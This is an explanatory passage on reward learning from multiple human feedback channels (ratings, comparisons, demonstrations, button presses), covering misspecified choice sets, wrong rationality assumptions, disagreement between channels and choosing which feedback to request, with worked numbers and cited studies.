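Averaging can fail because the models use different scales. Suppose a model trained on three ratings values soup at 8 and pasta at 6, while a model trained on a thousand comparisons values soup at 0.2 and pasta at 1.0. The averages are 4.1 for soup and 3.5 for pasta, so three ratings outweigh a thousand comparisons. Joint inference would rank pasta higher, because each comparison adds its own likelihood.

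In the tests by Baur and colleagues, averaging separate models scored far below the joint model on three tasks: 55 against 100 on the cliff grid, 47 against 95 on the trap grid and 60 against 94 on the spacecraft. The gap was small on the grid with rare rewards (94 against 100). Averaging is still attractive when nobody can write down a likelihood for one kind of feedback, or when the separate models already exist.

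### Learning the link from examples

All these methods start from a formula for how people behave. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a network to predict rewards from behaviour, using behaviour collected from many tasks whose rewards are already known. For a new task, the network takes only the behaviour as input and predicts how good each situation is.

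In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it somewhere. The demonstrations were gestures that reached towards the goal but never picked anything up. Copying them could not move the object, so the imitation methods made no progress. The arm trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for an arm trained on the true rewards.

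Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough examples and a flexible enough network, this method approaches the best result that the behaviour allows. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate wishes from mistakes, but the method avoids this limit by also using known rewards. The guarantee holds only if the new behaviour comes from the same source as the examples, so it doesn't cover a network trained on patient teachers and then used with an impatient one.

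This approach also needs many examples. The gesture experiment used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 gestures and 10,000 situations labelled with their rewards. In a version with misleading demonstrations, the arm covered 78% of the distance after training on that much data, but only 2% after training on 80 tasks with 100 labelled situations each. When the labels missed some regions, the network sometimes gave high rewards to useless situations there, and the arm moved toward them.

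In principle, a network trained on presses and smiles together would learn that a smile adds no information to a press. Schwarzer and colleagues haven't tested this, because their experiments simulated only one kind of behaviour at a time.

### Options the teacher never had

The choice formula divides by a sum over everything the teacher could have done, and the learner usually has to guess what those options were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, bigger pack on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and small portions.

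Suppose the robot thinks the shopper is equally likely to care about packaging or about value for money, and that the preferred pack is worth 2 points more in either case. With β at 1 and both packs as options, the purchase has a likelihood of 88% if the shopper cares about packaging and 12% if they care about value. If the shopper saw only one pack, the likelihood is 100% in both cases, so the purchase is no evidence of which they care about. The robot can misread silence in the same way if it assumes that a teacher who had left the room was watching and chose not to press the button.

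Freedman and colleagues used grids with lava to simulate several kinds of mismatch between the robot's list of options and the person's. The mismatch did the most harm when the two lists only partly overlapped and the best option was on the robot's list alone. In that case the average loss was about 2.1 points and the largest loss was 24.7. The average loss for the other kinds was 0.2 points or less.

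In one such case, the simulated person could choose only between two long paths through lava, and took the slightly better one. The robot's list of possible choices contained shorter paths with less lava, so the person's choice was the worst on that list. The robot inferred that the person wanted long paths with a lot of lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a designer who is unsure should assume a large set of options, which makes the worst case less likely. This is only a rule of thumb, since the robot in the supermarket went wrong because it assumed too many options.

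### Teachers less reliable than assumed

A wrong value of β also does harm, and overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose one of two blocks is worth 2 points more than the other, and the robot asks which is better. A teacher with a β of 0.2 answers correctly 60% of the time, but a robot that assumes a β of 2 becomes 98% sure after a single answer. If the robot instead assumes a β of 0.2 when the teacher's is 2, it gives nearly perfect answers too little weight. It still learns in the right direction, but slowly, and needs ten matching answers in a row to become 98% sure.

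In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found this asymmetry in simulations and recommend estimating β separately for each kind of feedback. They tell a person what the reward is, collect feedback, and choose the β that makes that feedback most probable. Estimating β this way also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen.

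In a follow-up test, seven real people gave both comparisons and demonstrations. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Estimating β helped the learner learn more from demonstrations and did no harm with comparisons. It helped especially when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to ask for, because the learner could then avoid the slippery controls.

Other channels can make up for one that is worse than the learner assumes. Baur and colleagues made the simulated comparisons and demonstrations nearly random, added noise to the ratings and made the stops much rarer, without telling the learner. These are the scores on the cliff grid, where the learner with all four channels had scored 100:

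| Unreliable channel | Learner with only that channel | Learner with all four |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 47 | 90 |
| Demonstrations | 15 | 38 |
| Ratings | 30 | 100 |
| Stops | 29 | 100 |
| All of them | – | 43 |

The figures are rough because each is an average of only ten runs. Bad demonstrations did about as much damage as four bad channels together, probably because the learner treats every step of a demonstration as a separate, careful choice, so one careless demonstration looks like a lot of evidence.

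### What disagreement can reveal

Sometimes a signal shows at once that the learner's assumptions are false. If the teacher does something that wasn't on the learner's list of the teacher's options, the list is wrong. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the learner then fall back on a safe policy.

More often the evidence is statistical. Suppose the robot's model predicts that the teacher will press after 80% of right blocks and 20% of wrong ones, and will take 5% of right blocks and 60% of wrong ones back out of the box. If half the blocks are right and the two signals are independent given whether a block is right, the teacher should press for a block and later remove it about 8% of the time. If this happens 30% of the time, something in the model is wrong, even if presses and removals are each as common as predicted. The teacher may be pressing to console the robot after mistakes, or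 a press may mean "wrong".

A robot that had only the button would never have noticed the problem. The disagreement doesn't show which channel is wrong, but the robot can find out by considering several interpretations, as it did when it didn't know what a press meant, or by trying a block whose outcome it already knows. Agreement is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because a teacher who misjudged the block will both press the button for it and leave it in the box.

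### Is another channel worth its cost?

Jeon and colleagues suggest asking for the kind of feedback expected to provide the most information, after allowing for how much of the teacher's time it takes. The information that matters is what each kind adds to the feedback the learner already has. Suppose a press follows 80% of successes and 20% of failures, and a smile follows 60% of successes and 20% of failures. The press provides 0.28 bits on average. The smile would provide 0.12 bits alone, but it adds only 0.08 bits to the press, even if the two are independent given the outcome. A press from a second person who judged the block independently would add 0.18 bits.

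The best kind of feedback also changes as the learner progresses. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared how much different kinds of error-free feedback narrow down the possible rewards in a simple grid. With five signals of one kind, demonstrations narrowed them down the most and stops the least. With unlimited signals, comparisons did best, because they can cover any two paths, including ones no sensible demonstrator would take. Jeon and colleagues likewise found it best to begin with demonstrations and switch to comparisons later. Ghosal and colleagues add that this order is wrong for an unreliable teacher, whose comparisons are more informative than their demonstrations from the start.

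The time a person spends giving feedback matters as well as the number of signals. In Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, robots learned people's preferences almost twice as fast from spoken-style comments as from comparisons, because a person has to watch two performances to compare them but only one to comment on it.

Sometimes a learner finds out more from feedback in a new environment than from a new kind of feedback. For example, feedback from a second room showed how much the teacher valued a block landing on the shelf. Larian and colleagues' method therefore chooses informative environments first, then looks for feedback that takes little effort to give within each one. With the same amount of feedback, it produced better behaviour in new environments than spreading the feedback evenly.
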